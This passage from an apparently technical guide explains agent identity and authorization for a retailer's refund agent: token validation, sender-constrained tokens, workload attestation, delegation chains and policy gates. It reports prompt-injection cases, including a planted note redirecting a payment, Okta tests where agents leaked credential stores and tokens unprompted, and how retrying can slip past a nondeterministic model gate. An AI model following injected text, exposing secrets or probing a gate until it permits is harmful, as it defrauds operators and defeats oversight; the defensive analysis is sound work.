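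10. Mapping to a local principal. The gateway uses the issuer and the subject together to find the agent in the retailer's own register. If it used the subject alone, another trusted issuer could give the name "refund-agent" to a different program. If it finds no match, it should refuse the request and not create an account.

The gateway must run the first three checks before the others because it can't trust the token's claims until it has verified the signature. If the replay check marks a token's ID as used as soon as the gateway sees it, a thief without the private key can send a stolen token, fail the possession check and still prevent the real agent from using it. The gateway should record the ID only after every other check has passed, and it should look up and record the ID in a single step so that two simultaneous copies can't both get through. If an agent's connection drops after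 a payment and the agent retries, the gateway should return the stored result instead of making a second payment.

Large companies have also got these checks wrong. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors forged tokens with a stolen signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one US government agency. Microsoft, which ran the email service, explained in 2023 that the key was for consumer accounts and that its mail software should have refused it for business accounts. The software accepted the forged tokens because their signatures were valid and the mail developers had wrongly assumed that a shared library checked which accounts the key was for.

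*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft that responded to such attacks, recommends limiting what each signing key can sign and putting an explicit audience and scope in every token. It also sets a baseline token lifetime, with some flexibility where an operator can revoke tokens or detect a compromise. That seems right, because a token that lasts all day is hard to defend without revocation, while a five-minute token has little need for it. For payments, the retailer should probably use both short lifetimes and revocation, and reject requests if the revocation service doesn't respond.

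### One good token and five bad ones

At 10:02 the refund agent presents the token above with a fresh proof that it holds the key. The token passes all ten checks. The gateway would reject each of these variants:

| Variant | What is different | Check that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The header says "none" and the signature is missing | Permitted algorithm |
| B | The subject now reads "payments-admin", with the old signature | Signature |
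| C | The identity provider issued it for the shipping service | Audience |
| D | It expired at 09:45 | Validity times |
| E | An exact copy, sent by a thief who lacks the private key | Proof of key possession |

Anyone with a text editor can make A and B. The identity provider signed C, D and E, so a gateway that checked only the signature would accept all three. They are also the more likely problem in an agent deployment, where tokens pass through many tools and end up in logs.

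The audit store should record which check failed. A run of expired tokens probably means a clock is set wrong, while several copies of a token presented without its key suggest that the token was stolen.

### Keys, tokens and what a thief needs

An operator can choose how much a caller must prove. The simplest credential is an API key, a fixed secret string that the caller sends with each request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, observes that an API key doesn't prove identity, since any person or service that has the key can use it, and that it typically gives access to everything the service offers. A bearer token also works for whoever presents it and is just as easy to steal, but it is better than an API key because it can carry an expiry time and a scope.

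Sender-constrained tokens add the possession check. One way to implement them is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension of OAuth, the common standard for giving programs limited access through tokens. The agent creates a key pair and keeps the private key, and the identity provider puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For every call, the agent signs a small proof containing the request method, the address it is calling, the time, a unique ID and a hash of the token. The gateway checks the signature and compares the key with the fingerprint. A proof captured on its way to the shipping service won't work at the refund gateway because it contains the wrong address.

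DPoP doesn't sign the body of the request. If a proxy between the agent and the gateway decrypts the traffic, it could change $120 to $180 and the proof would still be valid. Operators who worry about this need a signature over the body as well.

Mutual TLS creates the same binding through the connection. The client and server both present certificates, whereas in ordinary TLS, the encryption behind secure web pages, only the server does. The token contains a fingerprint of the client's certificate. This suits companies that already manage certificates for their machines. It is awkward when a load balancer ends the encrypted connection before the gateway, because the gateway must then rely on a forwarded header for the certificate.

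The last option, workload identity, changes how a program gets its credential. A workload is a running program, and SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of standards for giving each one a name and a short-lived credential to prove that name.

| Credential | What a thief needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The string | Often broad, with no expiry |
| Bearer token | The token, until it expires | Leaks through logs and tools |
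| DPoP token | The token and the private key | Leaves the request body unsigned |
| Token bound to mutual TLS | The token and the certificate's private key | Needs the TLS connection to reach the checker |
| SPIFFE certificate | Its private key, or a way to run code that qualifies for one | Depends on how precisely the operator describes the program |

SPIFFE can also issue its credential as a JWT, which by itself is a bearer token. Someone who reads "we use SPIFFE" in a design document should ask which credential format the system uses.

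None of these stops an attacker who controls the agent while it runs. An attacker who steers the refund agent with a malicious ticket doesn't have to steal the key, because the agent will sign the request itself. Sender constraint protects against theft, and works well only if the agent can't read the private key.

SC Media reports that researchers at Okta, which sells identity software, spent several months testing how agents handle secrets they can read. The agents were built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, and ran on several underlying models. One agent, when asked to fill in a form for a fictitious business, entered its whole credential store into a visible field, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub access token, though nobody had asked for them. In another test, the researchers simulated the takeover of the Telegram account that controlled an agent. The agent refused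 to give them a token in the chat but could be manipulated into posting a screenshot that showed it. A third agent handed over a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens, and then advised revoking it.

These are individual incidents and don't show how often agents do this. Okta also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies should manage agents through identity controls. Still, one such form is enough to lose an API key, and the remedy is the same however often this happens. Besides keeping the payment key away from the agent, the retailer can bind the agent's token to a private key, so that a screenshot of the token would be of little use to anyone. A separate process should hold the private key, because an agent that could read it might paste it into the same form.

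### What attestation proves about a program

A program needs a secret to prove its identity, but something has to check its identity before giving it the secret. Workload attestation avoids this circularity by having the surrounding system confirm the program's identity. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE and its software implementation, SPIRE, as one way to identify and authenticate agents.

The refund agent gets its identity roughly as follows. An administrator registers the name "refund-agent" with a description of the program, such as "container image with this hash, running under this service account". A small SPIRE helper runs on each machine and first proves to the SPIRE server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider. When the refund agent starts, it requests an identity from the helper without sending a password. The helper looks up the calling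 process through the operating system or container platform and compares the result with the registered description. If they match, the agent gets a certificate with its name, which is valid for an hour by default and is later replaced with a new one.

The certificate is evidence that a process fitting the description was running on an approved machine when it requested the certificate. The strength of that evidence depends on the description. If the description is only "any process of user 1001", a script that the agent downloads and runs under the same account also fits. A description with an image hash is much narrower, but it still doesn't cover changes to the process's memory after it started.

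Attestation also doesn't establish how the agent will behave. The image that the retailer approved can contain a bug. The image doesn't include the ticket that the agent is reading, or the language model if it runs on a provider's servers. Leong found two backends behind one model name, and an attestation of the calling program would have been identical for both. An agent that serves Alice and the warehouse employee from one process has the same identity in both conversations.

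The same problem can also develop gradually. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes a risk framework from the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organization. The framework uses the term "identity drift" for an agent whose capabilities grow while its authorization stays the same. If the retailer gives the refund agent a tool for sending email, the name on the agent's certificate needn't change. Someone should have to review the registration whenever the agent's tools or model change. Attestation can force a review when the change alters the image hash, but it won't detect a new model served from the same address.

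### Why the agent should not log in as Alice

Alice could avoid all of this by giving the agent her password. NIST reports that people commonly do this, with both personal and company credentials, and objects that it removes accountability. If the agent misread a ticket and acted on it, the audit store would record the action as Alice's. NIST considers this especially serious for financial transactions and health records, where an organization may need proof of who did what.

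If an agent signed in as Alice, the retailer would lose a clear log, and the agent would have her refund limit instead of its own lower one. If the agent misbehaved, the retailer couldn't shut it out without also locking out Alice. Her account may also give the agent access to her email and payroll records, which it doesn't need for refunds.

Running the agent on Alice's laptop under her local account causes much the same problem, even if she never types a password into it. NIST suggests a hardened harness (the software that surrounds the model and controls what it can do) or a sandbox to limit what a local agent can reach. It also warns that agents, which can ask users for input through MCP, might ask for credentials. The MCP specification advises against using this feature to request sensitive information, but a tired employee may still answer such a request.

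NIST's remedy is to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to bind these to the person or system that operates it, so the retailer can still find the human behind the agent. Delegation allows one token to identify both the agent and that human.

In October, NIST followed with ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat every agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. An agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a human should be involved when the stakes are higher. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and call for a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter.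 They apply to both company and consumer agents, in proportion to the risk.

NIST doesn't claim that a separate identity is enough. It says that stopping a confused deputy, for example, takes delegation, least privilege (granting only the access a task needs), separate policy and deterministic access decisions. The warehouse employee's request was such a case, since the agent's identity was genuine. NIST also concedes that current standards and products don't fully meet every tenet. The tenets are design guidance based on more than 600 responses to the February concept paper, and NIST hasn't yet demonstrated them in its laboratory.

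Separate identities have some drawbacks. Kantara's framework includes orphaned identities, which remain after a company has retired the agent, and dormant credentials that someone else can pick up. A retailer that starts a new agent for every ticket could accumulate thousands of these in a week. Short-lived certificates help because abandoned ones expire automatically, but the registrations behind them don't. Separate identities can also reduce privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what this implies for the people they act for. If a customer's personal agent used one permanent name everywhere, shops could combine their records and reconstruct the customer's activity. This hardly matters for Alice's work at the retailer, because the retailer needs to know which employee made the request.

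### Two identity checks that failed

ServiceNow makes software that companies use to run internal services such as IT support. CVE-2025-12420, a flaw in its AI platform, let someone who had not logged in impersonate another user and do whatever that user could do. AppOmni, the security company that found it, traced it to two weaknesses in how the platform accepted requests from outside. The secret that authenticated an outside integration was the same for every customer, so it couldn't show which integration was calling. The platform then linked the caller to a local account using only an email address.

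An email address is an unproven claim of identity, and it is easy to guess. The missing check was the last of the ten, which maps the request to a local principal based on evidence that the caller controls that account. The customers' login protections, including second factors, didn't help because the request bypassed them. ServiceNow updated most of the installations it hosts in October 2025, and the flaw became public in January 2026.

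The second case is in Microsoft Entra ID, the identity service that many companies use for their staff. Each customer has a tenant, a separate directory of users. In July 2025, the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema reported that an old Entra programming interface did not properly check which tenant a certain kind of internal token came from (CVE-2025-55241). An attacker could therefore use a token from one tenant to impersonate users in another, including administrators. Microsoft fixed the interface within days and told Mollema that it had found no sign of abuse.

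In a JWT gateway, the equivalent failure would be checking the issuer and the subject separately. The token came from a real tenant and named a real user, but the tenant had no authority to speak for that user. Mollema also noted that these internal tokens lasted 24 hours and that nobody could revoke them in that time, so there was no revocation check either.

In both cases, the weak point was matching a credential to a particular person's account. Two cases can't show how common this weakness is, but they suggest an easy test. The retailer could present a genuine credential from one trusted party with the name of a user who belongs to another, and check whether the gateway rejects the request.

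### Callers from unknown organizations

So far, the retailer has known every issuer in advance. Suppose a customer's shopping agent asks the gateway for the $120 back. A company unknown to the retailer built the agent, and the agent's token has a valid signature from an issuer that isn't on the retailer's list. The second check correctly rejects the token, but the customer still wants the refund.

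Federation, in which one organization accepts another's statements about identity, is the established method between partners. The retailer and the orchestration company could agree on issuers, keys and names in a contract, but that doesn't work for thousands of strangers. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, one of the newer proposals that NIST mentions, lets a program carry a user's identity from one application to another, but both applications must already trust the same identity provider.

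Strangers' agents also lack the credentials that identity systems require. Kantara's group points out that anyone can create an agent without a standard process for issuing credentials, copy it in large numbers and have it pose as a human. The US government hasn't solved this for its own agents either. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the official Doug Cossa acknowledges that US agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

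NIST's project at first left such agents out but has since widened a little. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the project now covers consumer-facing uses as well as company ones, and that NIST wants to begin with baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing delegation. In its August post, NIST acknowledges that a company has little or no control over the identity of a consumer's agent and may not be able to tell the agent from the consumer, especially if the two share a password. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at authenticators for agents that it could bind to a user's identity, but NIST describes that work as early.

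Other proposals identify clients by internet domain name. The Web Bot Auth group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a way for automated clients to sign their web requests with keys that their operators publish. A related OAuth proposal lets a client use a web address as its name and publish a description of itself there. Either would let the retailer confirm, without a prior contract, that a request comes from whoever controls a particular domain. The retailer could then recognize the same operator later and limit or block its requests.

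Control of a domain is weak evidence that its operator is honest, though, and a blocked operator can register another domain for a few dollars. Flanagan reports that agent identification came up repeatedly at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in late 2026, including at a session on delegation and traceability for agents. That session was a "Birds of a Feather" meeting, where the IETF discusses whether to take up new work, so a standard probably won't be finished soon.

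In the meantime, the retailer can ask the customer, whom it already knows, to authorize the unknown agent. It can send the customer to its own login page, ask whether this agent may request refunds on their orders, and issue its own short-lived token for that purpose. The gateway then verifies a token from an issuer it trusts and treats the unknown company's statements only as data. The refund request can go into Alice's queue instead of straight to the payment system. Any daily limit should count requests per customer and per order, because someone could get around a per-agent limit by creating more agents.

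## Limiting what the request may do

By 10:03 the gateway has verified that the caller is the refund agent and that Alice is the employee behind the call. It must now decide whether to allow this refund.

Developers use the word "scope" for the authority a caller requests, the authority it is granted, and the authority an action needs, and confusing these can cost money. For example, the orchestration layer may have requested permission to issue refunds of any size, and the identity provider may have granted refunds of up to $200, while the action at the gateway needs $120 on one order. Once the token exists, the gateway compares the action with the grant and ignores the original request. The unused $80 is still a risk because a malicious ticket could steer the agent into using it, so the retailer should keep each grant as close as it can to what the action needs.

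### Four limits on one refund

Effective authority is what a request may do after every limit has applied. It is the intersection of the user's rights (U), the agent's rights (A), the task's limits (T) and current policy (P):

E = U ∩ A ∩ T ∩ P

For amounts of money, the intersection is the smallest limit. If Alice may refund up to $500, the agent may refund up to $200, and the customer paid $120 for the order, the refund can be at most $120.

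| Request | Alice | Agent | Task | Policy now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 on the $120 order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| $150 on the $120 order | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| $300 on a $300 order | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse or hold |
| $120 on the order, during a freeze on refunds | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |

Alice and the agent could both refund $150 on a more expensive order. On this $120 order, a $150 refund would give the customer $30 more than they paid, but a gateway that checked only the employee's and the agent's limits would allow it. If the warehouse employee requested the $120 refund, the intersection would be empty whatever the agent may do, because that employee has no refund rights.

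Current policy needs to be a separate term in the formula because grants go out of date. If the retailer freezes refunds on a recalled product at 10:02, a token issued at 10:00 still allows them. Policy can also depend on the declared purpose of a request. When several agents pass a task along, each one adds another set to the intersection.

Permissions expressed as words are harder to intersect than amounts. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* gives the example of a programming interface (API) where "write" includes the right to read. If Alice has "write" and the agent has "read", comparing the two words finds no overlap, although both may read. That mistake only blocks legitimate work, but merging grants can add permissions that neither grant contained. In the standard's format, one entry that lists two actions and two kinds of data covers all four combinations. If a program may read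 contacts and write photos, and software merges the two entries into one, the program can also write to the contacts. Each API defines these fields in its own way, so the standard has no general method for comparing two grants.

The gateway can avoid computing the whole intersection by checking only the actual call. For a $120 refund on a particular order, it checks whether Alice may issue the refund, whether the agent may, whether the task allows it, and whether policy allows it now. If all four checks pass, the call is inside the intersection.

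### One call, from parsing to decision

The gateway's decision starts from the tool call the agent sent, not from what the agent wrote about it. But the gateway and the tool can read the same call differently. Tool calls usually arrive as JSON, a text format of named fields, and a careless or hostile sender can include the field "amount" twice, with values of 120 and 900. If the gateway reads the first value and the refund tool reads the last, the gateway approves $120 and the tool pays $900. The gateway should refuse any call that repeats a field, and it should send the tool its own parsed version of a call, never the original text.

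Agents phrase the same action in different ways, so the next step is to put the call into a standard form. Faramesh (Fatmi) keeps only the parts that affect execution, such as who acts, the operation, the resource and its parameters. It fills in default values, replaces synonyms with words from a fixed list, sorts the fields and computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the result. In one example, an English request to deploy the payments service to production and two differently worded tool calls all become the same record, so a rule about production deployments only has to match that record.

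The hash also ties a permit to one action, so a permit for $120 doesn't work for $150. This helps prevent double payments. When Fatmi sent a million copies of one request through 64 parallel workers, no copy ran a second time. But it can also block legitimate refunds. If Alice gives a customer $20 for a late delivery and later another $20 for a scratch, both calls may have the same standard form, so the second looks like a repeat. Faramesh lets a policy mark an action as repeatable, but for payments that would remove the protection against paying twice. A better solution is a refund ID that stays the same when the agent retries and changes when Alice wants another payment.

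A rule applied to exact text gives the same answer to the same text every time, so Fatmi's claim that decisions based on an agent's raw proposals can't be deterministic is too strong. But the rule may give different answers to two texts that mean the same thing. Normalization fixes this only for the synonyms on its list. If the list has "prod" but not "prd", a rule about production will miss "prd", so the gateway has to refuse values it doesn't recognize.

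Checking only the text of a request may not be enough. Suppose, for example, that the agent may read files only in /refunds/receipts. The path /refunds/receipts/../payroll starts with the permitted directory, but ".." means "go up one level", so it leads to /refunds/payroll. A program can work that out from the text. But if /refunds/receipts/latest is a symbolic link to the payroll directory, the text doesn't show this, and the gateway has to look up the link's target in the file system. Leong's earlier text-only check would have let through 34 deletion attempts that used such links. The link could also change between the check and the read. A careful tool therefore opens the file once, checks what it has opened and works only with that open file. Paths in OAuth grants need the same treatment, since Lodderstedt and colleagues specify that servers compare strings exactly as written, with no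 normalization.

Next, the gateway looks up the facts that the caller can't set: what the customer paid, earlier refunds on the order, Alice's limit and the agent's limit. Many policy engines keep no such records and, as Gazitt and colleagues note, rely on the enforcement point to send every attribute they need. The gateway must take these attributes from its own lookups, not from fields such as "role: supervisor" in the request body.

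Fatmi recommends collecting the facts before evaluation and making no network lookups during it, so that an auditor can replay the decision from the same inputs. This leaves a gap when two requests arrive together. Requests to refund $70 and $60 on the $120 order could both pass because neither check would show an earlier refund. The duplicate check won't catch them because their hashes differ. The retailer should reserve the money in the order database in the same step that checks the balance, and release it if the payment fails.

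Finally, the policy engine applies its rules, and the gateway allows the call, refuses it or holds it for approval. An error or a timeout counts as a refusal. Sending a reason with each refusal is useful, but the reason can differ by recipient. Gazitt and colleagues show a response with one explanation for the administrator, which names the policy that failed, and a vaguer one for the user.

### What OAuth scopes leave out

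OAuth's original way to limit a token is a short label such as "refunds". This works for fixed permissions like reading a profile, but a label can't express "refund up to $120 on order 7731" unless the retailer invents a new one for every refund. NIST says that concern over static, coarse scopes led to Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), the standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues. RAR replaces the label with a structured object:

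```
{
  "type": "https://retailer.example/refund",
  "actions": ["issue"],
  "identifier": "order-7731",
  "maxAmount": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "120.00"}
}
```

The standard defines the first three fields, and the retailer would define "maxAmount" itself. The server that issues tokens must refuse a type or field it doesn't recognize. It can grant something other than what the client requested, for example because the user approved less or picked particular accounts, so it must return the details of the grant along with the token. If the request travels through the user's browser, the user can change it on the way. To guard against this, the client has to sign the request or send it to the server directly.

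RAR makes a grant precise but can't keep it current. The gateway can get a current decision by querying a policy decision point when a call arrives, using the Authorization API of Gazitt and colleagues. The API comes from AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards. A query names a subject, an action and a resource, and may add context such as the time. The response is true or false. The API doesn't specify a policy language, so two vendors' engines can receive the same query and return different decisions.

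Each query has one subject, so checking both Alice and the agent takes two queries. The gateway can put both in one message and specify how the engine processes them. Under "deny_on_first_deny", the engine stops at the first refusal, so a request passes only if both Alice and the agent are allowed to make it. Under "permit_on_first_permit", it stops at the first approval. That would bring back the confused deputy problem, since the warehouse employee would get the $120 because the agent may issue it.

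The Authorization API became final in January 2026 after a vote of 81 to 1 with 25 abstentions (OpenID Foundation, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, 2026). Several extensions that agents need are still drafts, according to the OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* page. Two people have also proposed additions to OAuth. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that RAR has no metadata to describe its types, so clients have to learn them through separate agreements. OAuth also leaves the decision to issue a token to local policy, and Gazitt (2026), in *AuthZEN Profile for OAuth 2.0 Token Issuance*, would have the token issuer consult a policy decision point first.

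| Document | What it adds | Status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RAR (RFC 9396) | Structured limits in a grant | IETF Proposed Standard |
| Authorization API 1.0 | A standard query for each call | Final |
| COAZ and its MCP binding | A mapping from tool calls, including their parameters, to AuthZEN queries | Working group drafts |
| Access Request and Approval Profile | A way to request approval after a refusal | Working group draft |
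| Profile for Obligations | Actions that the gateway must perform to honor a decision | Working group draft |
| Zehavi's proposal | Descriptions of RAR types and clearer errors | Individual draft |
| Gazitt's proposal | A policy query before a token is issued | Individual draft |

The retailer can build on RAR and the final API today. The missing obligations profile matters because the final API allows, but doesn't require, a gateway to reject a "true" that comes with extra information the gateway doesn't understand. If the retailer's rule is "allow, but notify the fraud team", the retailer has to make sure its own gateway sends the notification.

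### Letting a model describe the call

Fixed rules work well when the facts are in a database, but they are less help when a user asks an agent in plain language to "pay back Bob", because no table records whether a given bank account fits that request. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri et al., 2026) uses a language model to answer five questions about each tool call, then applies fixed rules to the answers to make the decision. In the paper's example, a user wants to return $1,500 to Bob. While reading the transaction list, the agent finds a note from an attacker, Eve, with instructions to send the money to her.

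| Question for the model | Possible answers | Answer for the payment to Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | True, false | True |
| Is the user's goal clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible | Clear |
| Could the action do serious harm? | High, low | High |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | Direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned | Direct |
| Do the arguments fit the request? | Aligned, misaligned | Misaligned |

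The software goes through an ordered list of rules and applies the first that matches. It refuses the call if the user wants no action, if the goal is incomprehensible, or if the tool or the arguments are misaligned. A high-risk call must also have a clear goal and a tool that the task needs. The software also refuses a call if an answer is missing or garbled. The rules allow only eight of the 96 possible combinations of answers. The misaligned argument alone is enough to refuse Eve's payment. The agent gets the reason and can try again with Bob's account.

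Ma and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two sets of simulated tasks in areas such as banking, email and shopping, with 7,545 attack cases for each model. They compared it with two other defenses, CaMeL and IPIGuard. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads untrusted data, and it controls where that data may go. IPIGuard restricts the agent to a graph of tool calls that a model generated in advance.

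| Defense | Qwen3-235B: attacks succeeded | Qwen3-235B: tasks completed | MiniMax-M2.7: attacks succeeded | MiniMax-M2.7: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.49% | 62.37% | 2.85% | 62.77% |
| CaMeL | 0.46% | 42.21% | 0.27% | 25.83% |
| IPIGuard | 3.14% | 41.96% | 0.91% | 30.27% |
| MetaPermit | 0.00% | 50.13% | 0.08% | 53.92% |

Ma and colleagues read the six cases that make up the 0.08% and found that the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning, where the model rejected it. On the much smaller Qwen3-8B, however, 1.50% of attacks succeeded, and 5.83% in the banking tasks, which are the closest match to a refund. The abstract's claim that no malicious call ran covers only the two larger models.

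With the protection, models also complete far fewer open-ended tasks. Qwen3-235B's completion rate fell from 45% without a defense to 9% on shopping tasks, and from 69% to 19% on GitHub tasks. CaMeL and IPIGuard did even worse on those tasks, partly because the models often failed to produce the complete programs or executable calls that the two designs depend on. Ma and colleagues present those figures as out-of-the-box performance, which seems fair.

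In 70 cases chosen because they involved a refusal, the agent completed 60% of the tasks when it received the reason for the refusal and 50% when the gate blocked the call silently.

### When the description is wrong

The rules can't verify whether the model's answers are true. If the model wrongly labels Eve's account as aligned, the rules will allow the payment every time. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their guarantee as architectural rather than semantic.

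In one test for such errors, the model received 95 malicious calls along with text that revealed the questions and the rules and asked for the answers that would pass. None of the calls got through. That is encouraging, but zero failures in 95 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of around 3%, and the attack didn't adapt to the model's responses. The planted text changed the risk answer in 16.8% of the calls. They were stopped mostly by the judgments about the tool and the arguments.

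Ma and colleagues also write that retrieved content can't affect the first two answers, because these depend only on the user's request. In the same experiment, however, the first answer changed in 2.1% of calls and the second in 1.1%. This may be chance, since the model doesn't always give the same answer twice. But their software asks all five questions in one prompt that also contains the earlier tool results, so nothing isolates the first two from the attacker's text.

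Chance is a bigger problem than those small percentages suggest. In another test, the model described each of 50 calls 20 times, with identical input. All five answers stayed the same across the 20 runs for only 6% of the calls, and the final decision stayed the same for 42%. MetaPermit allowed the other 58% in some runs and refused them in others, so an agent that keeps retrying could eventually get a call allowed. When a model answered only "permit" or "deny", the decision stayed the same for 32% of the calls. The paper's "31% more consistent" is the relative difference between 42% and 32%.

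In a sample of cases, MetaPermit let fewer attacks through and completed more tasks than that simpler guard, and Ma and colleagues attribute this to the output format. However, the MetaPermit prompt also contains detailed warnings about untrusted tool results that the guard's much shorter prompt lacks, so the format may not explain all of the difference.

Rules that don't use a model compare $150 with $120 the same way every time, and no wording in a ticket can change the result. MetaPermit's five questions don't cover the order's balance, so its model might well call $150 aligned. But the retailer's numeric rules can't determine whether Alice meant this order or another one on the same ticket. They also can't block a refund that is within every limit, even if a customer talked the agent into it, as Leong's in-scope deletions showed.

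The retailer can use both the fixed rules and the model's description if the description can only take permission away. The fixed rules set the limits first, and the model's answers may then cause an allowed call to be refused or held, but never the reverse. A wrong description can block a legitimate refund but can't raise anyone's limit. The retailer should also set each tool's risk level in a fixed table, with payments always rated high, so that no planted text can lower it.

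### When a person should approve

Holding a call for a person to review makes sense when that person can supply something the rules lack. A $150 refund on a $120 order would be wrong even if a manager approved it, so the gateway should refuse it outright. A $300 refund on a $300 order is over the agent's limit but within Alice's, so the retailer could let her approve it. Irreversible payments are also good candidates for review.

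The OpenID Foundation (2026) describes how this would work under its draft approval profile. When an agent tries to pay a vendor more than a set threshold, the policy decision point refuses but marks the request as approvable. The agent keeps a reference to the request and can do other work. After a manager approves it through the company's normal process, the policy decision point evaluates the request again before any money moves. Faramesh also evaluates a held action again after approval. The second evaluation matters because the facts may have changed. For example, if a colleague refunds the $300 order while Alice is at lunch, her later approval shouldn't cause another payment.

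Alice needs to see what she is approving. The gateway should build the approval prompt from the standard form and the retailer's own records, because the agent's explanation may repeat whatever the customer wrote in the ticket. The prompt should show the amount, the order, the recipient and the limit that stopped the call. Her approval should cover only that call and expire soon.

NIST warns against relying on such prompts too often. It compares them to login notifications, which attackers send repeatedly until the victim accepts one. Similarly, when an agent asks constantly, people learn to click "allow" by reflex to keep their work moving, and a reflexive approval is no longer evidence that anyone is accountable for the action. NIST gives no measurements for agents, but the comparison is close enough to take seriously.

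The retailer's thresholds determine how often Alice has to approve a refund. If she handles 80 refunds a day and has to approve every one, she will probably stop reading the prompts within a week. If the gateway holds only refunds above $200, she may see two or three prompts a day. NIST also mentions "flight plans", which let a user approve a series of actions in advance. These reduce the number of prompts, but the gateway still has to check each call against the plan, and a plan to "process today's refunds" is as broad as the OAuth scope it was meant to improve on.

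## Passing authority from one agent to the next

Alice's request passes through two programs before it reaches the gateway, which then has to call the payment service. At each step, the receiving service needs to determine which program is calling and whose authority it is using. Some tokens identify both Alice and the calling program, while others identify only Alice.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines impersonation as the case where the next service sees only Alice, and delegation as the case where it sees both Alice and the agent acting for her. An impersonation token is still safer than Alice's password, because the issuer can limit it to one service, a few minutes or a single use. But the service can't tell the agent from Alice, so the retailer has the same problems with refund limits and logs as when the agent signs in with her password.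 With a delegation token, the service can apply the refund limits for both Alice and the agent, and record both names.

### One refund and three token exchanges

In a token exchange, a program sends the identity provider a token it has received and gets back a new one for the next service. The token it sends, called the subject token, shows whose authority is in use. The request can also name an audience for the new token and include an actor token, which identifies the program that will use the authority. The identity provider validates these tokens and applies its own policy to decide what to issue.

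For the refund, the help-desk program starts with a token that lets it call the orchestration layer on Alice's behalf. Each later call in this table needs one token exchange.

| Call | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actors | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help-desk program to orchestration layer | Alice | None | None | Orchestration layer |
| Orchestration layer to refund agent | Alice | Orchestration layer | None | Refund agent |
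| Refund agent to gateway | Alice | Refund agent | Orchestration layer | Refund gateway |
| Gateway to payment service | Alice | Gateway | Refund agent, orchestration layer | Payment service |

After approving the refund, the gateway makes the last token exchange and attaches the new token to the refund tool's call, so the agent never holds a credential for the payment service.

The sample token in the identity checks had the refund agent as its subject. In a delegated token, Alice is the subject and the agent is the actor. The main fields of the token that reaches the gateway would be these:

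```
{
  "iss": "retailer-idp",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "refund-gateway",
  "scope": "refund",
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-agent",
    "act": {"sub": "orchestration-layer"}
  }
}
```

The outer "act" field names the current actor, and the one nested inside it names the previous actor. A service must base its access decision only on the current actor and the top-level fields, such as the subject, audience and scope. Earlier actors are "informational only" under the standard.

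Under this rule, the retailer has to apply the agent's $200 limit at the gateway, or have the identity provider write the result into the new token's grant, for example as "$120 on order 7731". At the gateway, the refund agent is the current actor, so the gateway can apply its limit. At the payment service, the agent is an earlier actor, and the service may log its name but may not use it to allow or refuse the payment. The rule is sensible because the standard doesn't require each program in the chain to sign its own entry, so the list of earlier actors is only as reliable as the issuers that compiled it.

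A token exchange also doesn't necessarily reduce anyone's authority. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that recording a chain of delegation is different from narrowing it. In both of the standard's worked examples, for instance, the new token has the same scope as the old one and expires at least 50 minutes later. The exchange doesn't link the two tokens either, so cancelling the old one doesn't automatically cancel the new one.

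An operator who intends delegation can also end up with impersonation. If the orchestration layer authenticates itself but leaves out the actor token, the new token will name only Alice. Even if the request includes an actor token, the identity provider may omit the actor from the new token. The gateway should therefore refuse any call from an agent whose token has no "act" field.

The identity provider must also check who is allowed to act for Alice. Her token can contain a "may_act" field that names the orchestration layer as an eligible actor. If the identity provider let programs exchange tokens without authenticating, anyone who stole her token could trade it for tokens to other services.

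### Why the agent must not forward Alice's token

Sending Alice's first token all the way to the payment service would be simpler than exchanging it along the way, but the retailer would have to turn off the audience check so that each service could accept tokens meant for a different one.

Suppose it did, and the warehouse employee sent the refund agent a genuine token for the shipping service. The agent forwards the token unchanged. The gateway confirms that the signature is valid and the agent is registered, but it relies on the agent to have checked whether this person may request refunds, while the agent relies on the gateway to do so. The $120 goes out because the gateway trusts the agent, so the agent is again a confused deputy. Forwarding also leaves a copy of the token with every service on the route, and any of them could reuse it.

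The Model Context Protocol prohibits this practice, which its documentation calls token passthrough. Under the November 2025 revision, a client must name the server for which it wants a token, and the server must reject tokens that weren't issued for it. A server that calls another service must get a separate token for that call and must not pass on the one it received. Judging by Dissanayaka's account, the July 2026 revision keeps this approach.

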